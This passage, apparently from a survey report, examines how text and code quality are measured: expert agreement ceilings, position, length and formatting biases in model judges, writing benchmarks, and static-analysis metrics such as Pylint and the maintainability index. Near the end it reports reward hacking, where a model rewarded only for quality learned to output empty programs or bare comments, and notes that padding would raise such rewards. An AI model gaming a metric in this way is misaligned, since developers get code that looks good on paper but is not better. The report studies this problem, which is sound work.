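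| How often the judge picks the better option | How often it matches the expert |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 100% | 80% |

A judge that matches one expert's answer key 68% of the time does as well as another expert would. A perfect judge would match only 80% of the key, because the other 20% is wrong, so a judge that scored 90% would have to be reproducing some of the expert's mistakes. A judge's accuracy therefore means little unless we also know how often other experts match the same key.

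A perfect judge would score higher against a more accurate answer key. If three such experts make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 90% of the time, so that judge would match it on 90% of pairs. If the experts all trained in the same place and learned to overrate the same kind of proposal, they will agree more often without being right more often, and adding more of them won't help much.

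The formula can also be used to estimate reliability from agreement. If two equally reliable experts agree on a share *a* of pairs, and *a* is above one half, each is right with probability (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2. For the 77% agreement in *TASTE*, this gives 87%. If the answer key were right that often, Fable 5's 60% agreement with it would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%. The key is probably more accurate than the researchers who checked it, because it contains only confident choices. If it were right 95% of the time, the other researchers would be right 80% of the time and Fable 5 would be right 61% of the time.

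Errors in the answer key don't explain the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers. On the 63 pairs where the other researchers supported the key's answer, Fable 5 still matched it only 64% of the time.

### Judging choices by their results

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave humans and models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model, and measured how quickly their experiments led to a good solution. This avoids using opinions as the answer key. The person or model under test only planned experiments and interpreted the results. A separate model, Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code, so that programming skill would not count as taste.

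Each attempt had 40 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt on each problem was the standard. If that attempt took 20 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because results differed greatly between problems. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

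This kind of test gives full credit to an unpopular choice that works, but it defines taste more narrowly. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with fast, reliable scoring and did not test whether anyone could pick a problem worth solving. The solutions also showed little sign of originality. A model classified the human solutions and 540 of the models' final solutions, and identified none with a component that wasn't already in the literature.

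Opus 5 roughly equalled the best experts on four of the *TasteVal* problems, with a multiplier of 1.12, but matched the researchers' preferences in *TASTE* only 51% of the time. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks are very different. In *TasteVal*, a model can try an idea, see the score and change course, whereas in *TASTE* it has to predict from a short description what a particular researcher will prefer. Nobody carries out the *TASTE* proposals to see whether that researcher was right.

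Jaffe and Sherburn also tried withholding the scores, which brings the task closer to writing an essay. On the same four problems, Opus 5 dropped from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Four problems are too few to rule out chance. The experts in the comparison had seen their scores, so the result doesn't show how humans would have done without them. The drops do suggest that part of the models' success depends on having a reliable signal to follow.

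Some outcome measures still depend on opinion. In *TastyBench* (2025), Mahajan and colleagues rank research papers by how fast they gather citations, which they consider a decent measure of how much a paper helped its field. This requires no panel of experts, but researchers choose what to cite, so a fashionable paper can rank high without being very useful.

### Is disagreement noise or a difference in taste?

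The ceiling calculation assumed that one option is really better and that experts sometimes miss it. But the same 68% can arise without any mistakes. If 80% of readers firmly prefer one version and 20% the other, two readers picked at random will agree 68% of the time. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether experts disagree because some are mistaken or because their tastes differ.

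Repeated grading can show whether experts disagree because of noise or because their tastes differ. An expert who judges the same pairs again after forgetting them will contradict their earlier verdict on 32% of the pairs if the cause is noise, but will give the same answers if it is a stable difference in taste. The cause also affects what a developer should do. If it is noise, the majority vote of nine experts would be right 98% of the time. A vote of nine would also reliably find the majority's favourite when tastes differ, but a fifth of readers would still get the version they like less.

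The best argument for treating disagreement as noise is that much of it comes from mistakes. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had Fable 5 classify 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what will work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
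| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear whether the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work account for 32%. A model shouldn't learn these errors, and more careful reading could remove many of them. Keeping only confident verdicts is an easy way to get a cleaner answer key.

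The argument against filtering is that it also removes real disagreements. In the fiction study, experts and lay readers disagreed systematically about the same kind of prose, which random errors would not produce. Among the safety researchers, 21% of disagreements were about priorities. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal because it was a simple first step, while a colleague thought it lacked novelty. Each understood the other's reason but kept their own ranking. A test made only of pairs with a clear winner gives little evidence of how a judge handles such cases.

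Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, met the same problem when it tried to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would choose. Its predictions were right 66% of the time, and three attempts to improve them failed, including one that used a model that read both answers side by side. The company was reluctant to attribute the remaining errors to "irreducible taste", because close choices seemed to depend on things it had not measured, such as whether an answer fitted the person's situation. For example, a cook and a caterer could choose different rice answers, and someone who knew their circumstances could predict both choices.

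Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion between two researchers adds something that averaging their scores doesn't, but they had too few comparisons to tell whether averaging helps. The average of two researchers' pre-discussion scores agreed with outsiders 57% of the time, compared with 59% for one confident researcher alone. Even if all the disagreement were random, averaging two people's scores would be expected to raise 59% only to about 61%, assuming normally distributed scores and errors, and a gain that small can't be detected with 44 comparisons.

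The largest category in the table, different expectations about what will work, fits neither side well. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will carry over to new models, they can run the experiment, and until then it makes sense to average their forecasts. But an experiment can't settle a disagreement about how much weight to give novelty relative to feasibility.

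## Language models as judges of writing

Experts can't read everything developers need to compare, so developers use model judges for most comparisons. But a model judge's verdict may depend on the order of the answers, their length and their formatting.

### From prompt to verdict

A careful comparison has five steps:

1. A program builds a prompt from the user's request, the two answers (labelled A and B) and instructions on what to look for.
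2. The judge writes down its reasons, either freely or criterion by criterion.
3. It gives a verdict of A, B or tie in a fixed format that the program can read.
4. The program swaps the two answers and asks again, with no memory of the first round.
5. The program combines the two verdicts.

For the last step, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, suggest a cautious rule. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and anything else is a tie. If the judge picks whichever rice answer it reads first, the two verdicts disagree and the result is a tie. Asking only once, with the answers in random order, takes half as many calls to the judge. Single verdicts are still unreliable, but the effect of order evens out over many comparisons.

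The wording of the prompt matters too. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tried several prompts for judging short stories. Some listed qualities such as imagery and tension, while others asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, the forum the stories came from. For each family of models, they kept the prompt that worked best on 500 practice pairs.

Having a model judge a pair of texts twice, once in each order, costs about $0.001 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026). At those prices, judging 10,000 pairs costs about $10 with Gemini and $150 with Claude.

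### Position

Zheng and colleagues tested three language models as judges on MT-Bench, their set of 80 questions on subjects from writing to maths. GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, to produce two similar answers, and each judge compared the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer 75% of the time. That fell to 11% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so the label "Assistant A" caused part of the bias.

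Soumik reports that position bias has almost disappeared, measuring at most 0.04 for five newer judges. This is the share of verdicts for one side minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the same side always wins. But each test pair contained the same answer twice, and the judges of 2023 also called identical answers a tie. Order may still matter when two answers differ but are about equally good. Soumik cites another 2026 benchmark, JudgeSense, in which eight of nine judges tended to always pick A in pairwise tasks.

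Swapping the answers corrects for position but not for length or formatting, because a long answer is just as long in second place.

### Padding tests, old and new

The best-known evidence that judges reward padding comes from a small test by Zheng and colleagues. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding any information. Then they put the new list in front of the old one, so each point appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. A tie counted as a pass, so GPT-4 may not have marked the padding down in the other 21.

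Soumik ran a similar test on newer judges, using 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Another set paired plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
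| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges still favoured longer text. Claude's apparent preference for shorter text amounts to a net six verdicts out of 50, which could be chance.

Soumik treats a tie as the right verdict for these pairs. But if the extra words are pure padding, the shorter answer is better and a good judge should score close to −1. None of the five judges scored near −1. They were much better at noticing missing content. When Soumik cut an answer short and paired it with the complete version, they chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. Evaluators can correct for length statistically after collecting the verdicts, but this doesn't make the judge better at recognising padding.

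### Formatting and AI prose

For four of the five judges, the preference for Markdown was stronger than any preference about length. To check whether this simply reflected what people find readable, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough, but a small sample can't explain the gap at the upper end of the judges' range. The 300-word rice answer, with its four headings, would benefit from both preferences.

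Language models may also favour their own writing when they act as judges. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers considered the result inconclusive because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

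Later evidence suggests that language models favour AI prose in general, not only their own. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) took 280 paragraphs of New Yorker fiction for *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write a version from a summary of the content. As a judge, GPT-4o chose the published paragraph only 7.5% of the time. Since Claude wrote half of the AI versions, GPT-4o must have preferred Claude's paragraphs to the originals at least 85% of the time, so it wasn't just recognising its own work.

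### How often judges match human readers

Three benchmarks give a judge pairs of texts and measure how often it picks the same one as human readers, so guessing would score 50%. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the third, WritingPreferenceBench.

| Benchmark | Data | Human reference | Prompted judges | Trained judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 2,480 pairs of stories by people | Reddit upvotes | 58–73% | Up to 78% |
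| Writing Quality | 4,729 comparisons from five datasets | Expert or crowd verdicts, or the author's standing | 41–64% | Up to 74% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 1,800 pairs of model-written texts, a third of them Chinese | Scores from trained annotators | 42–69% | 47–82% |

The prompted judges did best on LitBench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the story with more upvotes in 73% of pairs. Fein and colleagues tried to make upvotes a fairer measure of quality. The two stories in a pair answer the same prompt, their upvotes differ by at least a quarter, and the more popular story was posted later, so it had less time to collect votes. Longer stories had won 65% of the original pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. Upvotes still reflect jokes, timing and the author's reputation as well as quality. Fein and colleagues didn't measure how often an individual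 reader would pick the more popular story, so it's unclear how close 73% is to the best score a judge could achieve.

WritingPreferenceBench contains texts by 20 language models, in genres from poetry to product manuals. Ying and colleagues first removed texts with obvious errors. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3, with three annotators scoring each text. A pair of texts entered the benchmark only if at least two of the three annotators agreed on which was better and the texts' scores differed by at least one point. On these pairs, 14 language models prompted as judges chose the text the annotators preferred only 53.9% of the time on average. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro did best, with 68.7% in English, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%.

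Ying and colleagues also report large swings in scores between genres. In Chinese poetry, one reward model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%, which they interpret as a sign that models learn brittle rules for each genre. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so they appear to come from only 11 pairs. Random guessing would get two or fewer of 11 right about 3% of the time. With 21 models, eight genres and two languages, a few such scores should occur by chance.

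The Writing Quality benchmark, from Chakrabarty and colleagues, is the most varied of the three. Its overall score is a simple average over five datasets, which hides large differences.

| Texts compared | Who chose the better one | GPT-4o | o3 | AI detector | Edit-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Yorker stories and model-written stories | Three experts | 56.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
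| Model-written paragraphs and edited versions | Three professional writers | 37.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Chatbots' creative writing | Users | 55.4% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Award-winning authors and student imitations | Nobody, the author wins by assumption | 47.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 67.3% |
| New Yorker paragraphs and model versions | Nobody, the author wins by assumption | 7.5% | 67.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
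| Average | | 40.9% | 64.3% | 65.0% | 74.3% |

The AI detector is Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It gets a perfect score on the last dataset without measuring writing quality, because the AI text there always counts as worse. On the three datasets where people gave verdicts, GPT-4o averages 50%, o3 62%, Pangram 59% and the edit-trained model 68%.

The edited paragraphs are the most relevant to padding. GPT-4o and o3 both score well below 50% on them, which means they tended to pick the versions that professional writers ranked lower. The project's editors often cut clichés and needless exposition, so the models may have been favoring text that still contained them.

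### Training a judge

Developers can train a judge on human preferences instead of prompting one. Chakrabarty and colleagues used paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had edited, scoring each version from 1 to 10. They assumed that each edit was an improvement. They trained ModernBERT-Large, a language model far smaller than GPT-4o, on 1,000 of these paragraphs to pick the edited version and predict the scores. This is the edit-trained model in the table. Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories, and their best models beat the best prompted judge by five points.

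Each of these models learned the taste of particular readers. The edit-trained model did no better than chance at predicting which creative answers chatbot users would choose. The model trained on Reddit votes scored between 47% and 54% on four of the five Writing Quality datasets. It scored 67% on the fifth, which compares award-winning authors with their imitators. That is the only one of the five where people wrote both texts, as on Reddit.

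It also transferred poorly to new AI stories. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and had the model pick the best and the worst. Crowd workers preferred the model's best pick to its worst 56.4% of the time. That is a small advantage for stories ranked so far apart, though the researchers take it as confirmation that the model generalises.

It is less clear whether judges of fiction should write out their reasons before deciding. Zheng and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning cut the number of times GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths question from 14 in 20 to 6 in 20. On LitBench, it lowered the accuracy of trained judges to 72%. Ying and colleagues found that prompted reasoning models did no better than other prompted models, but their best trained judge, which scored 81.8% in English, reasons before it decides. They present that score as typical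 of reward models that reason, but the other two they tested scored 56.8% and 62.5%. Standard reward models, which only output a number, averaged 52.7%. That average is doubtful because two of the four models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

Reasoning probably helps a judge most when there is something to check, such as a calculation. If a judge already favors ornate prose, its reasoning can still lead it to choose the ornate version.

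### Blind agreement and approval

A judge's measured agreement with people can depend on which texts are compared. Chakrabarty and colleagues had nine professional writers rank three versions of each of 100 texts by quality. The writers preferred the version with the higher score from the edit-trained model 66% of the time. An individual writer agreed with the model 55% of the time when two versions differed by half a point or less on the ten-point scale, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points, so the scores are nearly useless for ranking versions unless they differ substantially.

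In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an easier test. They were training a model to revise its own drafts, with a model judge supplying the reward. To validate their grading method, they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 score 100 texts against rubrics. Three human experts then read each judge's scores and reasons, and agreed with 90.3% of the evaluations.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the experts saw the judge's answer before forming their own. An expert who would have given a text 6 out of 10 might accept a 7 backed by sensible reasons, and might accept a 5 just as readily. If an expert working alone would reach the judge's verdict 70% of the time, and accepts two-thirds of the remaining verdicts after reading the reasons, the approval rate is 70 + 20 = 90%.

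Model judges are good at giving plausible reasons for doubtful verdicts. In an example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, a model preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, giving the reason that its version was "tighter and more focused". A reader who saw that explanation and only skimmed the two paragraphs might well agree.

Liu and colleagues also point out that the three judges gave similar average scores, from 7.05 to 7.35 out of 10 for general quality. But judges with the same average can still disagree about every text. The experts approved scores for single texts, whereas the training reward came from DeepSeek-V3.1 comparing the model's answer with a reference answer. The experts' high approval doesn't show that the judge was reliable at making those comparisons.

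A better test would have the experts score the texts before seeing the judge's evaluations. If that is too expensive, researchers could deliberately change the scores in some of the evaluations and rewrite the reasons to match. If experts approve most of the altered evaluations too, a 90% approval rate is only weak evidence that the judge's scores are right.

### When a model judge is good enough

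The best recent evidence for model judges comes from school essays. In a RAND report, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores for 235 argumentative essays with experts' scores on a six-point scale. In a small pilot, three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and their average error was about 16% of the scale. GPT-4.1's error was three percentage points lower, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues got good results from a single prompt containing the experts' rubric. GPT-4o's error was 12% with this prompt, 16% when they split the rubric into smaller criteria, and 33% when a program rewrote the prompt to improve its results on artificial examples.

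Three people are too few to represent human graders, and essays by pupils aged roughly 11 to 18 vary widely in basic competence. Telling a weak essay from a strong one is much easier than choosing between two fluent answers.

Chatbot answers can also differ in obvious ways. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In Soumik's test on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people 71% of the time. Ties counted as a third possible verdict, so chance agreement was only about 36%. The judge compared the answers in both orders, gave written reasons and scored them on five criteria, which raised its agreement by 7.5 points over a plain prompt. Part of the gain may come from comparing in both orders, because this produces more ties and people also declared some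 of these pairs tied.

Language models can also apply the same standard to every text. Dev and colleagues used settings that make a model give nearly the same score each time it judges the same text. This is useful for comparing versions of a system, although the scores can still be consistently wrong.

The evidence against model judges is strongest when both texts are competent. Padding usually falls into this category, because a padded answer is often correct, complete and fluent. *TASTE* included some of the strongest models of 2026, and even the best fell well short of the estimated agreement between researchers. In a study of slop, GPT-5 missed most of the passages that copy-editors had marked. Most of the judges in the writing benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, as o3 did compared with GPT-4o.

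Even a poor judge can be useful for comparing two systems if its mistakes are random. Suppose model X writes the better answer to 70% of requests, and the judge picks the better answer 60% of the time. X will win 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the comparisons. Over 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a developer can tell that X is ahead even though the judge is wrong 40% of the time. Now suppose that the other model writes longer answers, and the judge favors longer answers enough to shift five percentage points of the verdicts to that model. X wins only 49%, and collecting more verdicts will make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

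## Measuring code quality with static analysis

Code has an explicit structure, so a program can grade it without a person or a language model. Static analysis tools read source code without running it and report counts, scores and warnings. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which software practitioners cared most about the maintainability and readability of generated code, but published research has focused more on security. Of the 109 papers it reviewed, 34% studied security, 17% maintainability and 13% readability.

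### What a tool can compute

The simplest measure is size, counted in source lines, which usually leave out blank lines and comments. A duplication detector finds stretches of code that occur more than once, usually above some minimum length, and reports the share of lines they cover.

A linter checks code against a list of rules. Pylint, a linter for Python, sorts its messages into errors, warnings, refactoring advice and breaches of convention, and combines them into a score out of 10:

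score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactoring + convention) / statements

A file with 20 statements, one warning and three convention breaches scores 10 − 10 × 4/20 = 8. *PreMaQ* (2026), which tries to predict code quality before a model writes the code, uses this kind of score to measure code smells, patterns that often make code harder to maintain.

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. If the function is drawn as a graph with N steps and E connections between them, its complexity is E − N + 2. In practice, tools count the decision points, such as "if" statements and loops, and add one.

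The maintainability index combines complexity with size:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L

G is the cyclomatic complexity and L the number of lines. V is the Halstead volume, the number of operators and operands in the code multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of how many different ones there are. Radon, a free tool for Python, adds a bonus for comments and rescales the result:

MI = (100/171) × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4 C))

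C is comment lines as a percentage of source lines, converted to radians as if it were an angle in degrees. Radon sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 100 to 100.

### Two functions that pass the same tests

Take the short and padded versions of `count_even` again.

| | Short version | Padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Source lines | 2 | 12 |
| Comment lines | 0 | 3 |
| Decision points | Loop, even-number test | Empty-list check, loop, even-number test |
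| Cyclomatic complexity | 3 | 4 |
| Halstead volume | 15.5 | 53.8 |
| Maintainability index without the comment bonus | 84.7 | 63.8 |
| Maintainability index with the comment bonus | 84.7 | 88.8 |

The volumes count only arithmetic and comparison operators and their operands, the values on either side of them. In the short version, `n % 2 == 0` has two operators and four operands, all different, so the volume is 6 × log₂ 6 = 15.5.

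The two functions differ clearly in line count but hardly in complexity. The padded version has the higher maintainability index because three useless comments add 25 points to its score.

Pylint does better here. It flags the comparison with `True`, the line that assigns `counter` to itself and the loop over indices. But it doesn't flag the redundant check for empty lists or the comments, and by default it reports a missing docstring in both versions.

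### How 73 models differ

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran the static analysis tools Pylint, Radon and SonarQube on 65,663 Python programs. The programs came from 73 models answering competitive-programming problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The best-known models in the study date from 2025.

Maintainability measures varied most between models, and reliability warnings varied less. There were almost no security findings, because contest problems rarely involve files, passwords or databases. The table shows averages for programs that solved hard problems.

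| Model | Source lines | Comment lines | Complexity | Maintainability index | Pylint messages per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.3 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 76.0 | 45.3 |
| o3 | 35.9 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 60.5 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.7 | 17.3 | 12.9 | 66.7 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.1 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 40.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 46.7 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 39.7 | 127.3 |

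The study reports averages rather than standardised effect sizes, but some gaps are large. Nemotron's programs are 1.7 times as long as Claude's and 2.5 times as complex. Which model is best depends on the measure. Claude's programs are the shortest and simplest, but o3's have fewer Pylint messages per line.

Some of the gaps reflect how the tools score code. On easy problems, Gemini and DeepSeek wrote programs of almost the same length and similar complexity, yet Gemini's index was 81 and DeepSeek's was 65. Gemini averaged 12 comment lines per program and DeepSeek almost none, so the comment bonus probably explains most of the difference. Nemotron got more than 80 warnings per 100 lines at every difficulty level. It looks like Pylint is flagging one formatting habit, such as unusual indentation, on nearly every line.

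Longer programs also get more messages, so a count per program penalises length. Among correct programs by Qwen3-235B, the average rose from 5.2 messages per program on easy problems to 13.9 on hard ones, but the rate per 100 lines fell from 46 to 34. Counting per line penalises short programs instead, because some messages appear once per file regardless of its length.

Models that solved more problems tended to write longer code with more branches and comments. When Huang and colleagues pooled the programs from all the models, those that passed the tests were also longer than those that failed. The passing programs had a higher maintainability index and fewer maintainability issues in SonarQube.

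These patterns mostly disappear when each model is examined separately. The study reports separate results for the best model from each of ten organisations. For eight of these models, the programs that solved hard problems were shorter than the model's average program for hard problems, and for nine they had a lower maintainability index. So the pooled result may mostly reflect which models and problems the correct programs came from. Failed programs can also inflate the index, because some are unfinished and Radon gives an empty file a score of 100.

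The relationship also changed with the benchmark. On HumanEval, an older set of short Python problems, 29 of the models showed a weaker link between correctness and length, and the more accurate models tended to write code with fewer Pylint messages and a higher maintainability index.

### Which techniques improve the code

Developers have proposed hundreds of ways to get better code from a model. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of them and reran a selection under the same conditions. It judges code on four of the nine characteristics in ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard: correctness, readability and maintainability, efficiency, and security. Kadam scores each one separately and treats correctness as a control, since a change that breaks the program isn't an improvement. Only 70 of the studies measured any quality besides correctness and the one they were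 trying to improve.

Many techniques call the model several times, so comparing them with a single answer is unfair. A fairer baseline is best-of-n, where the model writes n programs and a script discards those that fail the public tests, then keeps the one with the fewest weighted findings from the analysis tools. The table gives results for Gemma 4 31B, one of the four models in the main experiment.

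| Technique | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Model judge's score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Instruction to write good code, best of four | 24.7 | 8.9 | 4.03 |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 24.6 | 9.2 | 4.21 |
| Second model role reviews the code | 23.1 | 8.8 | 4.16 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Model revises in response to analysis tools | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |
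| Reinforcement learning on tests and tool findings, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |

Cognitive complexity resembles cyclomatic complexity but gives extra weight to nested branches. A meta-analysis that Kadam cites found that cognitive complexity correlates with how long people take to understand code, but found mixed results for how correctly they understand it.

Best-of-four cut maintainability issues by 25% to 29% on the four models. Self-criticism, planning or a reviewer rarely beat it on any measure of maintainability or security. Asking for quality in a single call raised the number of issues by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines on every model.

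Feeding the tools' findings back to the model removed 61% to 63% of the issues, far more than best-of-four did. But the model judge scored the best-of-four code higher for all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points. Human ratings showed no clear difference. The feedback loop also lowered the pass rate on an extended version of HumanEval by up to 10 points compared with a single answer, but caused no such loss on newer contest problems. Fine-tuning similarly improved the tools' counts by a large amount but changed independent measures little.

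Issue counts can still be a reasonable guide to quality. Kadam rated 440 programs for readability and maintainability without knowing which technique had produced them, and the ratings had a correlation of −0.81 with the number of issues. But a count can become a poor target, since a model can remove the faults that a tool detects without improving anything else.

A broader test compared 66 published techniques with best-of-n on Gemma 4 31B. On the test's main target, one technique beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, 22 did worse by more than the margin, and 43 were within it. We would expect about two techniques to beat best-of-n by chance.

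### Fewer bugs than people?

In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) used SonarQube to compare GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems with human solutions from contest and practice sites. They reported that when GPT-4o had no examples to follow, the odds of a bug in its code were less than 1% of the odds in human code. This seemed to show that the model wrote much more reliable code than people.

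That figure is misleading. The percentages behind it add up to 100 across the human code and three sets of model code, so they are shares of all the bugs found, not rates per program. They imply about 500 bugs, of which 427 were in human code and 20 were in code the model wrote without being given examples. The dataset has several human solutions for each problem, and if the comparison included them all, the human code would have more bugs partly because it contained more programs. The same objection applies to a fine-tuned GPT-4o's apparent success, since that model was tested on only 480 of the 10,000 problems.

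SonarQube reports a "bug" when code matches a pattern that its rules associate with failure. It never runs the program, so a bug is also different from a wrong answer. When Santa Molison and colleagues ran 15 programs from each set, all the human ones passed. Of GPT-4o's programs, 53% passed when it was given no examples and 87% passed when it was given examples, which appear to have included human solutions to the same problem. Only 47% of the fine-tuned version's programs passed.

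Whether GPT-4o or people produced more code smells depended on the difficulty of the problem. On introductory problems, GPT-4o prompted without examples accounted for 51% of the smells found and people for 22%. On competition problems, GPT-4o accounted for 32% and people for 40%. People may write messier code under contest conditions, but models also fail hard problems more often, and static analysis tools find less to flag in an incomplete program.

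Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, used a different human baseline, functions from open-source projects. They gave models the description of each function and collected 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C. The models' functions had about half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity, but after controlling for size, complexity measures had little relation to defects. The shorter code isn't necessarily better, because the models saw only the description, and the human version may handle errors and special cases that the project needs.

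Human code had more of the problems typical of old, much-edited projects, while model code had more simple, repetitive ones such as unused parameters. Security findings were more frequent and more severe in the models' Python and Java, but human-written C had more of the severe memory errors. Kadam also cites a study of Java in which all four models produced more code smells than professional programmers, and the gap grew on more complex tasks.

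These results are compatible because they compare models with different kinds of human code. Contest entrants want to pass the tests quickly, professionals write reference solutions for others to read, and open-source functions accumulate years of changes. Whether models write cleaner code than people depends on the people, the tasks and the rules used to measure it.

### What the metrics miss

Here is a third version of `count_even`, which passes the same tests as the other two.

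```python
class ParityStrategy:
    def matches(self, n):
        return n % 2 == 0

class NumberCounter:
    def __init__(self, strategy):
        self.strategy = strategy
    def count(self, numbers):
        return sum(1 for n in numbers if self.strategy.matches(n))

def count_even(numbers):
    return NumberCounter(ParityStrategy()).count(numbers)
```

The four functions have complexities of 1, 1, 3 and 1, an average of 1.5, compared with 3 for the short version. But a reader has to follow a call through two classes to learn that the code counts even numbers. Pylint flags classes with fewer than two public methods, though adding an unused method to each would remove the warnings.

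*LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) argues that a score based on complexity is hard to game, because lowering it requires actual refactoring. The classes above are a counterexample, since splitting a function can lower its complexity while making the program harder to read.

Static analysis also misses inaccurate names. Linters can check whether a name follows the project's style or is too short, and Improta and colleagues use the length of a function's name as a proxy for how descriptive it is. Neither check would detect the error if someone renamed `count_even` to `count_odd`. Judged by length, `count_positive_numbers` would be the best of the three names, although it is just as wrong as `count_odd`.

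Static metrics also give little information about whether code fits its project. Suppose new code counts the items that meet a condition, but the project already has a function, `count_where`, that does this for any condition. A reviewer who knows the project would ask the author to use `count_where`, but a duplication detector would find nothing because the new code is written differently. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026), a study of how prompts affect generated code, treats static metrics as useful signals but not as a replacement for professional evaluation.

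In training, a model could learn to exploit all these gaps. Kadam cites one study in which nearly empty output got a perfect maintainability index, and another in which a model rewarded only for quality learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. Requiring the code to pass tests rules out those tricks, but not padding. If a developer rewarded passing tests and a high maintainability index, the padded `count_even` would get a higher reward than the two-line version.

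## How maintainers and model reviewers judge code that passes its tests

Static analysis can't determine whether new code fits the project it joins. Open-source projects leave that decision to maintainers, the people responsible for the project. A contributor proposes changes in a pull request, and a maintainer either merges them or asks for revisions.

### What maintainers rejected

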